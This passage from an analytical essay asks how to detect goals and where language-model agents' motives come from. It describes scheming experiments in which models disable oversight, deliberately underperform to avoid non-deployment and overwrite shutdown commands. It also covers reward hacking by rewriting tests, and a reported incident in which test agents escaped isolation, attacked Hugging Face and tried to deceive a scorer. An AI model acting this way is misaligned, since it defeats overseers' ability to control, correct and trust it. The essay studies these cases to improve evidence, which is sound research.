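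Researchers could adapt this for the copying robot. They could show people the robot fetching a stick because a chair leg blocks its arm, then take away the chair and ask what the robot will do next. People who think the robot is rational should expect it to use its arm, while those who think it has the same desire but follows a fixed routine should expect it to fetch the stick again. This would better test the whole intentional stance, though it would still measure what people think about the robot, not how it works.

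### Agent or device?

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, proposed comparing two kinds of model to see which one a system's behaviour supports. A device model lists reactions to inputs, such as turning right whenever there is a wall ahead. An agent model specifies a goal and predicts that the system will usually make the best move for reaching it. Each model assigns a probability to every move the system made, and multiplying these probabilities gives the likelihood of the whole trajectory under that model. Orseau and colleagues initially treat "device" and "agent" as equally probable, so the final odds are the ratio of the two likelihoods.

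Here is an invented example. A robot makes ten moves, and a device model gives each of them a probability of 0.9. The likelihood is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.349.

The robot might also be heading for the charger, and a model with this goal gives each move a probability of 0.8. Since there are eight places the robot could be heading for, the charger gets a prior weight of 1/8. It contributes

1/8 × 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.0134.

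If the other seven goals add little, the odds are about 26 to 1 that the robot is a device, which is a probability of about 96%.

Most of this lead comes from the prior weight, which contributes a factor of 8, while the device model's better fit contributes a factor of only about 3.2. If the two models swapped probabilities, so that the goal model gave each move 0.9 and the device model 0.8, the device model would still be ahead by about 2.5 to 1 after ten moves. The goal model would take the lead at the eighteenth move. An observer can therefore reach the wrong answer from a short trajectory because she considered many possible goals.

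The example is biased against the agent explanation because it gives all of the device side's weight to a single model. Orseau and colleagues also spread that weight over many models. In their experiments, a triangle moved around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device could react to the square directly ahead, which was one of six kinds, and to its own last move, which was one of four. That makes 24 situations with four possible moves in each, so there are 4²⁴, or about 281 trillion, different sets of reactions.

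When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the calculation favoured a device by more than 100 million to 1. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the calculation favoured an agent by more than 900 to 1. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would have been enough, was also classed as an agent, because the balloon was so hard to reach by accident. But the calculation also gave a 92% probability that 100 random moves came from a device. It has no option for "neither", so a high probability for one explanation may only mean that the other fits even worse.

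The result for the copying robot would depend on which models the observer included. If "the ball rolls" was not on her list of goals, the robot's movements around the chair would look pointless. She would also have to allow for changes of goal. In one of the experiments, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. An agent model that allowed occasional switches explained this far better than a device model, which in turn did better than an agent model with a single fixed goal. The copying robot gets a new goal whenever its generator fires, so an observer who assumed it had one lasting goal might well conclude that it was a device.

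Orseau and colleagues deliberately left out the design stance. Their "device" is a set of reactions, which is much narrower than a design. The correct description of the copying robot combines a mechanism that produces goals with a planner that pursues them, and neither side of their comparison includes such a model. An observer could add one. After a child touches the green balloon, the model that allows goal switches treats a change to green as no more likely than a change to blue, whereas a model of the goal-producing mechanism would predict green. If such predictions kept succeeding, they would be evidence of where the robot's goals come from as well as what they are.

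### Changing what an action does

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its way of acting if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe is not an agent on this definition, because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. The paper argues that a method like that of Orseau and colleagues may mistake such a rock for an agent, because the method considers only what a system actually does, not what it would do if things were different.

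Their main example is a mouse on the middle one of three icy squares. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 90% and on the left otherwise. The mouse chooses a direction, but a quarter of the time it slips and ends up on the opposite side. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.30. An experimenter now makes the ice so slippery that the mouse ends up on the wrong side three-quarters of the time. The two chances change places, so a mouse that wants the cheese will start choosing left once it has learned about the new ice. A mouse that went right whatever its movements led to would not change.

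Kenton and colleagues also describe a test for whether an agent values something for its own sake. The mouse responds to changes in the ice, so it seems to care which square it ends up on. The experimenter could hand out cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse is standing. If the mouse then ignores changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a means to cheese. The same test would work for the copying robot's motive to hold a stick. If somebody glued the ball to the floor and the robot learned that no stick could move it, the robot would stop trying to get the stick.

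A thermostat fails the test for being an agent because, if somebody replaced the heater with a cooler, it would keep switching the cooler on whenever the room was cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. They say much the same about most machines trained by reinforcement learning, since the training process adapts but the machine's way of acting no longer changes once training has ended.

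The copying robot passes the causal test with respect to the ball, and so counts as an agent in that respect, because if pushing no longer moved the ball but pulling did, the robot would record this and its planner would switch to pulling. It fails the test with respect to copying, because the generator would carry on copying people even if this started to lead only to broken plates. Only the robot together with whatever produced its generator might adapt to that change. An engineer would redesign the generator, and evolution would favour animals with a different one. The causal test can therefore distinguish the robot's own goal, a rolling ball, from the generator's function, which may be learning.

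Applying the test to such a robot isn't straightforward, however. Suppose the experimenter changes the ball so that it bounces when pushed, and the robot then behaves differently. The robot may have adapted its method to the new ball, or the generator may have copied the bounce and given the robot a new goal, which can look the same. Kenton and colleagues' proof that their procedure correctly identifies agents and their goals assumes, among other things, that agents always maximise expected utility. The proof doesn't cover the copying robot, which picks any desire from its store, although an experimenter could still carry out the test.

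### Degrees of goal-directedness

The causal test sorts systems into agents and others. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, wanted a score instead, and based it on Dennett's idea that we may credit a system with a goal to the extent that doing so helps us predict it. For a given goal, they consider models that pursue it with every degree of consistency and are otherwise as random as possible. They find the model that predicts the system best and calculate how much better it does than guessing:

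score = (average log probability of the system's choices under the best model) − log(1/n),

where n is the number of options at each choice.

For example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best model gives that choice a probability of 0.8, so the average log probability, using natural logarithms, is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 ≈ −0.50. Guessing at random between the two directions gives log(1/2) ≈ −0.69. The score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, and so does one that always runs away from it, because the position of the cheese predicts the movements of both equally well.

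One experiment by MacDermott and colleagues shows how behaviour can suggest the wrong goal. A simulated agent had to cross a grid and reach any square in a target area, which they enlarged from one square to four. The agent's score for this real goal fell as the area grew, since reaching a large target is weaker evidence of trying to reach it. But when they searched for the goal that best predicted the agent's movements, the score for that goal stayed high, because the agent always went to the nearest target squares, as if its goal were to reach only those.

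If someone scored the copying robot for the goal of rolling the ball, the score would be high for the few minutes when the robot had that desire and low for the day as a whole. Someone who saw only the low score could miss that the robot had pursued forty different goals in turn, each with great persistence. MacDermott and colleagues accept that their measure depends heavily on which variables the researcher includes. For example, a high score for a goal defined by the system's own actions would be as uninformative as a reward written to fit a policy.

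Researchers have also tried to measure persistence directly. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a task in which a language model builds a tower from 15 blocks. The tower falls at a certain height, and the model can either give up or start again. In another task, the model estimates heights from repeated measurements, each of which improves the estimate less than the one before. A high number of measurements could reflect either deliberate persistence or habit, because language models sometimes get stuck repeating the same output.

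Other work questions whether any such measure could be objective. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that some goal fits any behaviour, so we need a further standard, such as how useful the explanation is, to say that a system *meaningfully* has a goal, and that the choice of standard is arbitrary. It makes a similar claim about whether a system adapts, which would affect the causal test as well. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, partly because it is hard to tell a goal from a more detailed version of it. A robot that always rolls a red ball to the left may want the ball to roll, the red ball to roll, or the red ball to roll left.

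These criticisms are convincing against attempts to measure agency with a single number, but less so against narrower questions. A passenger's speed depends on whether we measure it relative to the train or the track, but once we have chosen, we can still get it wrong. Similarly, once a researcher has decided to ask whether the robot would still roll the ball if nobody laughed, she can find the answer by experiment. The problem of detail remains, because she has to decide which versions of a goal to distinguish before she can test for them.

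### Does the motive serve a further goal?

A second robot might also roll a ball after watching a child roll it, but only because it wants the child to laugh and this usually makes her laugh. The copying robot has no aim beyond the rolling ball. In an ordinary kitchen, the two robots may make exactly the same movements.

MacDermott and colleagues prove a result that explains why an intermediate aim can become "indistinguishable from a terminal goal". If a system's actions can affect a final outcome only through an intermediate one, the system's score for the intermediate outcome is at least as high as its score for the final one. For example, if the robot can make the child laugh only by rolling the ball, its behaviour is at least as good evidence that it wants the ball to roll as that it wants her to laugh.

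The table gives the results one would expect for the two robots from each method:

| Method | Copying robot | Robot that wants laughter |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire with photographs of the robot rolling the ball | Depends on the scene and the wording | The same, since the photographs are the same |
| Orseau and colleagues' comparison | An agent, if the observer lists the ball as a goal | The same |
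| MacDermott and colleagues' score for "the ball rolls" | High | Equally high |
| Kenton and colleagues' test, without laughter as a variable | Values the rolling ball for its own sake | The same, which is wrong |
| The same test, with laughter as a variable | Still rolls the ball when this no longer makes the child laugh | Stops once it has learned this |
| Reading the program | Finds "the ball rolls" and nothing it serves | Finds "the child laughs", with the ball as a means |

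Only the last two methods distinguish between the robots. Kenton and colleagues point out that if a researcher leaves out the outcome an agent values, their procedure will treat whatever directly causes that outcome as what the agent values. So she has to think of laughter before she can test whether a robot values it.

Watching the robots for longer could help if the second one had another way to make the child laugh, such as pulling a face. One day this robot might ignore the ball and pull a face instead. But if rolling the ball was always the easiest way to make the child laugh, this might never happen.

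Even a well-planned experiment can rule out only one further goal at a time. If the robot keeps rolling the ball when the child no longer laughs, it may want approval from the child's mother, or practice with sticks, or it may not have noticed that the laughing has stopped. Behaviour can therefore give good evidence that a motive serves a particular further goal, but it can't establish that a motive serves none. Calling a motive architecture-based implies that no expected benefit helped to produce it, so evidence from behaviour will always leave that claim less certain than the claim that the robot wants the ball to roll.

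Someone who can read the program is better placed, because she can see everything the generator uses. MacDermott and colleagues likewise expect that studying a system's workings could have advantages over studying its behaviour, if researchers learned to reverse-engineer neural networks. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, however, argues that such methods depend on what a system's internal states mean, which is also open to dispute. The copying robot's desires are easy to read because of how its programmer wrote them, but nobody labels the internal states of a trained neural network. If a researcher found a pattern of activity that appeared whenever a robot was about to roll a ball, the pattern might stand for "the ball rolls", "something round moves" or "do what the child did". She could narrow this down by having the child push a toy car and checking whether the pattern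 appeared again.

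## Where do the motives of language-model agents come from?

A language-model agent is a program built around a large language model, a neural network that developers train to continue text. The program gives the model a task and tools, such as a web browser, and carries out the actions that the model writes down. The copying robot's programmer wrote its motive generator and could say what it would do, but if a language-model agent has a motive generator, it may be somewhere in a network that nobody wrote line by line. The agent's aims might come from the text the model learned from, later training with rewards, its instructions or the program around it.

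### Four places to look for a motive generator

In pretraining, developers run the model on an enormous amount of text and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gives a higher probability to the word that comes next. After "She was thirsty, so she went to the", one adjustment might raise the probability of "kitchen" from 0.10 to 0.11. The model can eventually continue a story about a thirsty woman by having her fetch a drink. It has learned a lot about how motives arise in people, but a sentence about thirst is not the model's own motive unless it guides what the system does.

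Once a program carries out what the model writes, the ability to continue such patterns might work rather like the copying generator. Programmers often write about noticing a bug and then fixing it, so an agent that continues this pattern may set out to fix a bug that nobody mentioned. It could pick up worse aims in the same way. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) point out in *Lessons from a Chimp* that the training text also contains people's schemes for deceiving others and gaining power, and they think it reasonable to assume that models can copy them.

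Reward-based training comes next. The model attempts a task many times, something scores each attempt, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring attempts more likely. In one of the simplest algorithms, the change in the parameters θ is

Δθ = α × R × ∇ log π(attempt),

where R is the reward, α sets the size of the step, and the last term gives the direction in which the parameters must move to make that attempt more probable. Suppose that an agent whose program has failed a test can either repair the program or rewrite the test. In this invented example, a single parameter θ controls the choice, and the probability of rewriting the test is 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). At θ = 0 this is 0.5. The agent rewrites the test, the test passes, and R is 1. With α = 1, θ rises to 0.5 and the probability of rewriting the test next time rises to about 0.62.

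The training algorithm used the reward, but the reward was not part of the text that the model reads. After training, the agent may go on rewriting tests even when its work is no longer scored. Rewards may have built a motive generator that now works without them, or they may have built a habit that links failed tests directly to rewriting, with no description of an outcome in between. Training scores can't distinguish these possibilities, because both would have produced the same scores.

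Instructions are the most obvious source of aims. If a user writes "Book me a train to Leeds on Friday", the agent has a motive that the user produced. But the agent must first recognise the sentence as a request. The copying robot had separate stores for beliefs and desires, whereas a language model reads instructions, web pages and the results of its own actions as one long text. Its training determines which sentences it treats as requests. If a timetable page contains the sentence "Forward this page to all your contacts", a badly trained agent may forward it. Text that the agent found has then become a motive, much as a rolling ball led the copying robot to desire that the ball roll.

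The program around the model can be very short:

```
text = standing instructions + the user's request

repeat:
    output = what the model writes after text
    if output calls for a tool:
        run the tool
        add output and the tool's result to text
    else:
        give output to the user and stop
```

Nothing in this loop produces a motive of its own. But a programmer could add a line of code that puts "Find out where the smoke is coming from" into the model's input whenever a smoke detector goes off. That code would be a motive generator in Sloman's sense, and it would work without predicting any reward. The model would then work out how to find the source. So one line of code outside the network can give an agent an architecture-based motive, whatever the network contains.

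### Beaudoin's vacuuming robot

Beaudoin's 2026 essay *Why You Can't Say AI Is—or Is Not—Intelligent* credits current systems with deriving subgoals from a prompt. They break tasks into steps, call tools and revise plans that fail. He holds that a system that generates its own top-level motives has a different architecture. His example is a household robot that is vacuuming when it detects that its owner has collapsed. It produces a new motive, to summon medical help, and stops vacuuming. The robot can't have derived this motive from its assigned task, because summoning help doesn't contribute to vacuuming.

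A robot that calls a doctor for its collapsed owner might have derived the motive to call from another motive. If it has a standing aim to keep its owner safe and works out that a doctor would help, calling one is a means to that aim. If the sight of a collapsed person directly triggers the motive to call, the motive is top-level. If a doctor were already kneeling beside the owner, the first robot would have no reason to call, but the second might call anyway.

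A defender of language-model agents can also reply that training may have given them the same disposition. Suppose a language model controls a vacuum cleaner, and its prompt tells it only to clean the floor. It might well still call an ambulance for a collapsed owner, because in the text it learned from, people who find someone unconscious usually get help, and its later training probably favoured being helpful.

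The usual examples of unrequested aims give this reply weaker support. Summerfield and colleagues say that agents already form goals that humans did not instruct, and cite agents that decide to download a software library while solving a coding problem. On Beaudoin's distinction this is a derived goal, and it would lapse if the user withdrew the problem. A better example would be an agent that is asked to correct one date and also tidies several unrelated files. Even then, it may have read the request broadly, as a wish to have everything in order. The user could check by saying that she will delete the other files as soon as the date is right. If the agent understands this and still tidies them, its motive probably doesn't serve the request.

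Beaudoin asks that an agent not only produce motives but also give them different degrees of insistence, reconcile them with its existing goals and standards, and manage them over time. The short loop above does these further tasks badly. It calls the model only when a tool has finished, so if the owner collapsed at the start of a ten-minute job, the agent would not find out until the job ended. An engineer could add an interrupt, but would then need something like the nursemaid's filter to stop every noise in the house from interrupting the agent.

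He makes a similar point about attachment. Attachment changes which motives arise, so a system can remember a user without being attached to her. An agent might have a note that Maria is allergic to nuts and use it when she asks for a restaurant recommendation. If it were attached to her in Beaudoin's sense, reading that a manufacturer had found nuts in her usual cereal could give it a motive to warn her, whatever it was doing at the time.

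Most agents do differ from human beings in these ways, but the differences are of degree and of engineering. The basic step from deriving motives to generating them takes one line of code, or perhaps a disposition the agent already has from training.

### Reward as a shaper and reward as an aim

In a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that a system trained with rewards need not want rewards, contrary to what many people have assumed. In his view, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and these need not be about reward. In his example, an agent rewarded for eating pizza could come to prefer eating pizza without getting the reward to getting the reward without eating pizza, because training strengthened its interest in pizza. A "reward optimizer" would reliably have the opposite preference.

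In the formula for Δθ, R determines how far the parameters move, and the attempt determines the direction. If the agent was thinking about pizza during a successful attempt, the change makes such thoughts more likely. Nothing in the formula requires the agent to have a description of R.

Turner added a note in 2023 limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, such as the formula above. These methods directly adjust how an agent acts, without building a model of the world for it to plan with. If engineers instead build an agent that predicts the reward from each plan and carries out the one with the highest predicted reward, its choices do depend on expected reward.

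Even within these limits, training could produce a reward optimizer. A large network might develop a procedure for predicting what will score well and doing it, and training would strengthen that procedure whenever it worked. Language models also start reward-based training with some idea of what a reward is, because some of the text they learned from discusses how developers train AI systems. An animal or a simple robot would have to discover its reward signal before it could pursue it, but a language model could write "the grader will probably look for this" from the start of this training. If that led to a high score, such thoughts would become more common. Turner's argument therefore shows that being trained with rewards does not imply wanting them, but researchers still have to find out what each model wants.

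The phrase "reward hacking" makes the evidence harder to interpret because people use it for two kinds of behaviour. An agent may write the expected answers into a program so that it passes its tests without calculating anything, or it may find the file that records its score and change the number. An agent that writes in the answers may only be trying to make the tests pass, and might have no interest in the score. Even many examples of this first kind don't show that models pursue reward for its own sake.

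Philosophers face a similar problem with people and animals. In slides from 2026, de Font Reaulx describes two opposing demands on whatever serves as reward in natural agents. It should provide signals for learning, so it must be simple enough to match innate signals. It should also be what the agent fundamentally values and tries to achieve. A sweet taste could meet the first demand, but is a poor candidate for what a mother ultimately wants when she wants her daughter to be happy. For a language model, engineers can identify what meets the first demand, because they wrote the program that computes the score. They don't know whether anything in the model meets the second. They couldn't find out by fitting a reward function to the model's behaviour, because some reward function fits any behaviour.

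### Experiments on what models pursue

Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute reviewed experiments on "scheming", in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals that people don't want it to have. In one experiment, a model was given a goal, such as making public transport more efficient, and told to achieve it at all costs. The model then came across information that its developers wanted something incompatible with that goal. In some runs, the model disabled an oversight mechanism. This is alarming, but the experimenters had supplied the top-level goal, and disabling the mechanism was a means to it.

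In another experiment, the prompt gave the model the goal of advancing human progress through mathematics research. The experimenters also told it that it would not be deployed if it got more than 50% of its answers right. It did worse with this information than without it, and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. Again, a model that isn't deployed can't do the research, so the motive to fail the test may derive from the goal in the prompt.

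A third experiment comes closer to showing an aim that nobody supplied. Models working through a series of maths problems received an instruction to shut themselves down. Some overwrote the shutdown command, even when the experimenters had explicitly told them not to. A model might do this because it has a motive to keep running, or because training has given it a strong tendency to finish problems. Experimenters could test between these explanations by giving the shutdown instruction after the last problem. If the tendency to finish problems is the only cause, models should not resist at that point.

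Researchers often read a model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before it answers, to find out its motives. Other experiments suggest that this working can leave out what influenced the answer. When researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint about the right answer, the models frequently switched to the answer in the hint, but their chains of thought mentioned relying on it in only 20–30% of those cases.

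Summerfield and colleagues compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs, and when she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird". Her trainers took this as evidence that she could combine signs to make new meanings, but she may just have been naming the water and then the bird. To choose between these explanations, the researchers would have needed to know how often she produced meaningless combinations, but they mostly recorded the impressive ones.

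The psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded every interaction between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers, and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. He also considered that the animals might simply have been making signs for things they liked, more or less at random, until somebody gave them a treat. In Nim's longest "sentence", he asked for an orange over and over in 16 signs with no grammar.

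In their review, Summerfield and colleagues recommend fewer anecdotes, proper control conditions, clearer theories and no unwarranted use of mental terms. They want better evidence because they take the danger of AI systems scheming seriously. Their advice also applies to anyone who explains an agent's behaviour by a motive generator. Saying that an agent has a generator for a behaviour can explain as little as saying that it wants to behave that way, unless somebody specifies what triggers the generator and what would happen without it.

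### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running its agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and retrieve a "flag", data proving it had succeeded. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. Roughly 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

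Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack with a colleague from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the attack seemed motivated mainly by a wish to understand how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

The investigators had an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, classify the records of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour by motive, and an agent could have several. Of these agents, 97 were interested in the scorer, 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts, 44 in exploring whatever turned up, and 21 in helping other agents. The scorer was the main motive for around 60%, and solutions or records for roughly 30%. These figures are rough because METR had no time to check the classifications carefully and found the two leading motives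 often hard to tell apart. GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, and about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on it.

The agents' behaviour is better evidence than the percentages. They soon discovered how to work out the flags without breaking into anything, but they believed that the scorer would read the record of their work and fail them if they hadn't used the specified weakness. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so they could have passed by submitting the flags. Instead they put great effort into deceiving a checker that did not exist, and sometimes warned newcomers not to look at the flags. One would predict this of an agent that wants to pass and has that false belief. It would be hard to describe the behaviour as briefly without mentioning beliefs and desires.

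The agents' motive to understand the scorer was therefore probably derived. They wanted to understand it in order to fool it, and to fool it in order to pass. This does not explain why they wanted to pass by means their instructions ruled out.

Agents' motives come partly from the design of the task. The test's creators estimated that 30–40% of the target programs were impossible to exploit through the specified weakness, and the agents that began looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents at once, some with budgets for several days of work, and they could all find each other through a shared service. Without these conditions, the same models might have completed their tasks and stopped.

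Training may explain why the agents responded to the conditions as they did. If earlier training had rewarded agents for passing by any means, it could have strengthened a tendency to look for any way to pass. METR did not investigate this, because how the behaviour arose in training was outside the agreed scope. But it mentions that, according to OpenAI, agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and that an OpenAI researcher said the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases.

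An explanation based on training and task design is compatible with METR's explanation. An agent can want to understand the scorer because its task is impossible and its training favoured persistence. The two explanations conflict only if someone claims that a particular motive was the ultimate one, for instance that every agent wanted a high score for its own sake.

Some of the agents' choices count against that claim. Several risked failing their own tasks in experiments that could help only the others. One agreed to end its run early even though it still had a very large budget, reasoning that its own utility might already be near zero. An agent that cared only about its own score would have kept even a 1% chance of passing, since it had nothing to gain from the experiment. Either this agent thought it had no chance, or some other motive, such as helping the group or obeying a coordinator,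 influenced its choice.

Other agents did weigh expected benefits. One gave up a risky experiment after estimating that it would help in fewer than 5% of cases and that the risk might be over 20%. But this agent was only choosing among means, as the copying robot's planner does.

The best candidates for architecture-based motives are those of the agents that joined the attack without a clear reason. METR found that agents often didn't know how the attack would help them and only broadly hoped to find something interesting. They tended to take up whatever work was under way without thinking much about whether it would benefit their own tasks. Seeing others do something may have triggered a motive to do it too, as in Sloman's copying agent. However, a broad hope is still an expectation of benefit, and the agents may have assumed that anything the group learned would be useful to them.

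### What evidence would decide

The best evidence would come from rerunning the same models under changed conditions. Here is what three simple explanations of the cheating predict:

| Change to the test | The agent wants the score | The agent wants to complete the assigned task | The agent has a habit of cheating when it is stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| It knows that nobody will score the run | It loses interest in the scorer | It ignores the scorer and keeps looking for a way into the target | It tries to fool the scorer anyway |
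| It can have a pass without success, or success without a pass | It takes the pass | It takes the success | It does whatever it usually did in training |
| The usual ways of cheating no longer work | It invents new ones | It looks for new ways into the target | It repeats the old ones or gives up |

The second row is Turner's pizza test. It works only if the agent believes what the experimenters tell it, because an agent that suspects a trick may still behave as if someone were scoring it.

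Experimenters could look for a copying generator by showing an agent that others are doing something plainly useless to everyone. If the agent joins in, it is not doing so for the sake of what the group will learn. The experiment would need a control group of agents that saw no such activity, because an idle agent might have started the same thing by itself.

METR could not run tests like these on the model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access to it. OpenAI could still compare versions of a model saved at different points in training. Suppose a model cheats on 2% of impossible tasks before a training run and on 30% afterwards. If a second copy goes through the same run with no reward for cheating, and still cheats on only 2%, the reward for cheating caused the increase. This comparison would not show which column of the table the model belongs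 in, so researchers would need both kinds of experiment.

METR has called for investigations of this sort after incidents. According to the technology news site The Decoder, METR wants to know whether misbehaviour can be traced to specific training runs, whether it emerged suddenly, and whether the developer's planned countermeasures would address the causes. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

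### Giving a conversational agent explicit motives

Another approach is to build agents whose motives are easier to find. In *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI*, Mikeda and Goertzel (2026) observe that most conversational agents have no explicit system of motivation, and that any motivation they have is implicit in their prompts or training. They propose storing motivation in variables that engineers can read and that affect what the agent does.

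Their agent has needs suited to conversation, such as competence, reducing uncertainty, staying within legitimate bounds and caring for the user. Each need has a target range, and the agent tries to stay within it rather than maximise anything, since an agent that maximised care would never leave the user alone. When a need moves away from its target, it produces an urge, which can grow sharply as the gap widens.

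One of their two illustrations is a meditation guide. A student arrives in distress, which raises the agent's needs to care for the student and to be competent. These needs set its general manner, such as how attentive it is to the student. The agent then interprets the situation, compares possible actions and chooses to empathise before guiding the student's breathing. It produces words only after making this choice. Staying silent is one of the possible actions, so the agent can be silent for a reason. Finally, it compares the change in its needs with the change it expected and learns from the difference.

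This agent combines the two kinds of motivation. The student's distress raises the need to care without any forecast of benefit. But the agent then picks an action by scoring how well each one serves its goals:

Score(a) = Σ wᵢ × (geometric mean of the points in favour) × Π (1 − Dᵢₖ).

The sum runs over the goals, wᵢ is the weight of goal i, and each D is the strength of an objection, from 0 to 1. A geometric mean keeps one good point from hiding a bad one. For points of 0.9 and 0.1, the geometric mean is 0.3, while the ordinary average is 0.5.

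Mikeda and Goertzel say that strong objections, especially about legitimacy or safety, act almost as vetoes. But in their formula, an objection cancels only the contribution of the goal it belongs to. Suppose caring has a weight of 0.6 and legitimacy 0.4. Promising the student a cure scores 0.9 for caring, and a legitimacy objection of 1 reduces the legitimacy term to zero, so the total is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. A breathing exercise scores 0.3 for caring and 0.8 for legitimacy, for a total of 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.50, so the agent promises the cure. A designer could prevent this by entering the objection under every goal.

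Mikeda and Goertzel present their work as a partly formalised design, not as a validated theory or a complete implemented system. They also recognise that such an agent might learn to simulate compliance while pursuing a hidden objective. The variables can also mislead in a more ordinary way. A language model helps to suggest the agent's possible actions, so dispositions it acquired in training can affect what the agent does before the scoring begins. If the log shows that the need to care was high, an engineer can't assume that this is why the agent comforted the student. To check, she could set the need to zero and run the conversation again. If the agent comforts the student just as before, the motive came from somewhere else, most likely the language model.
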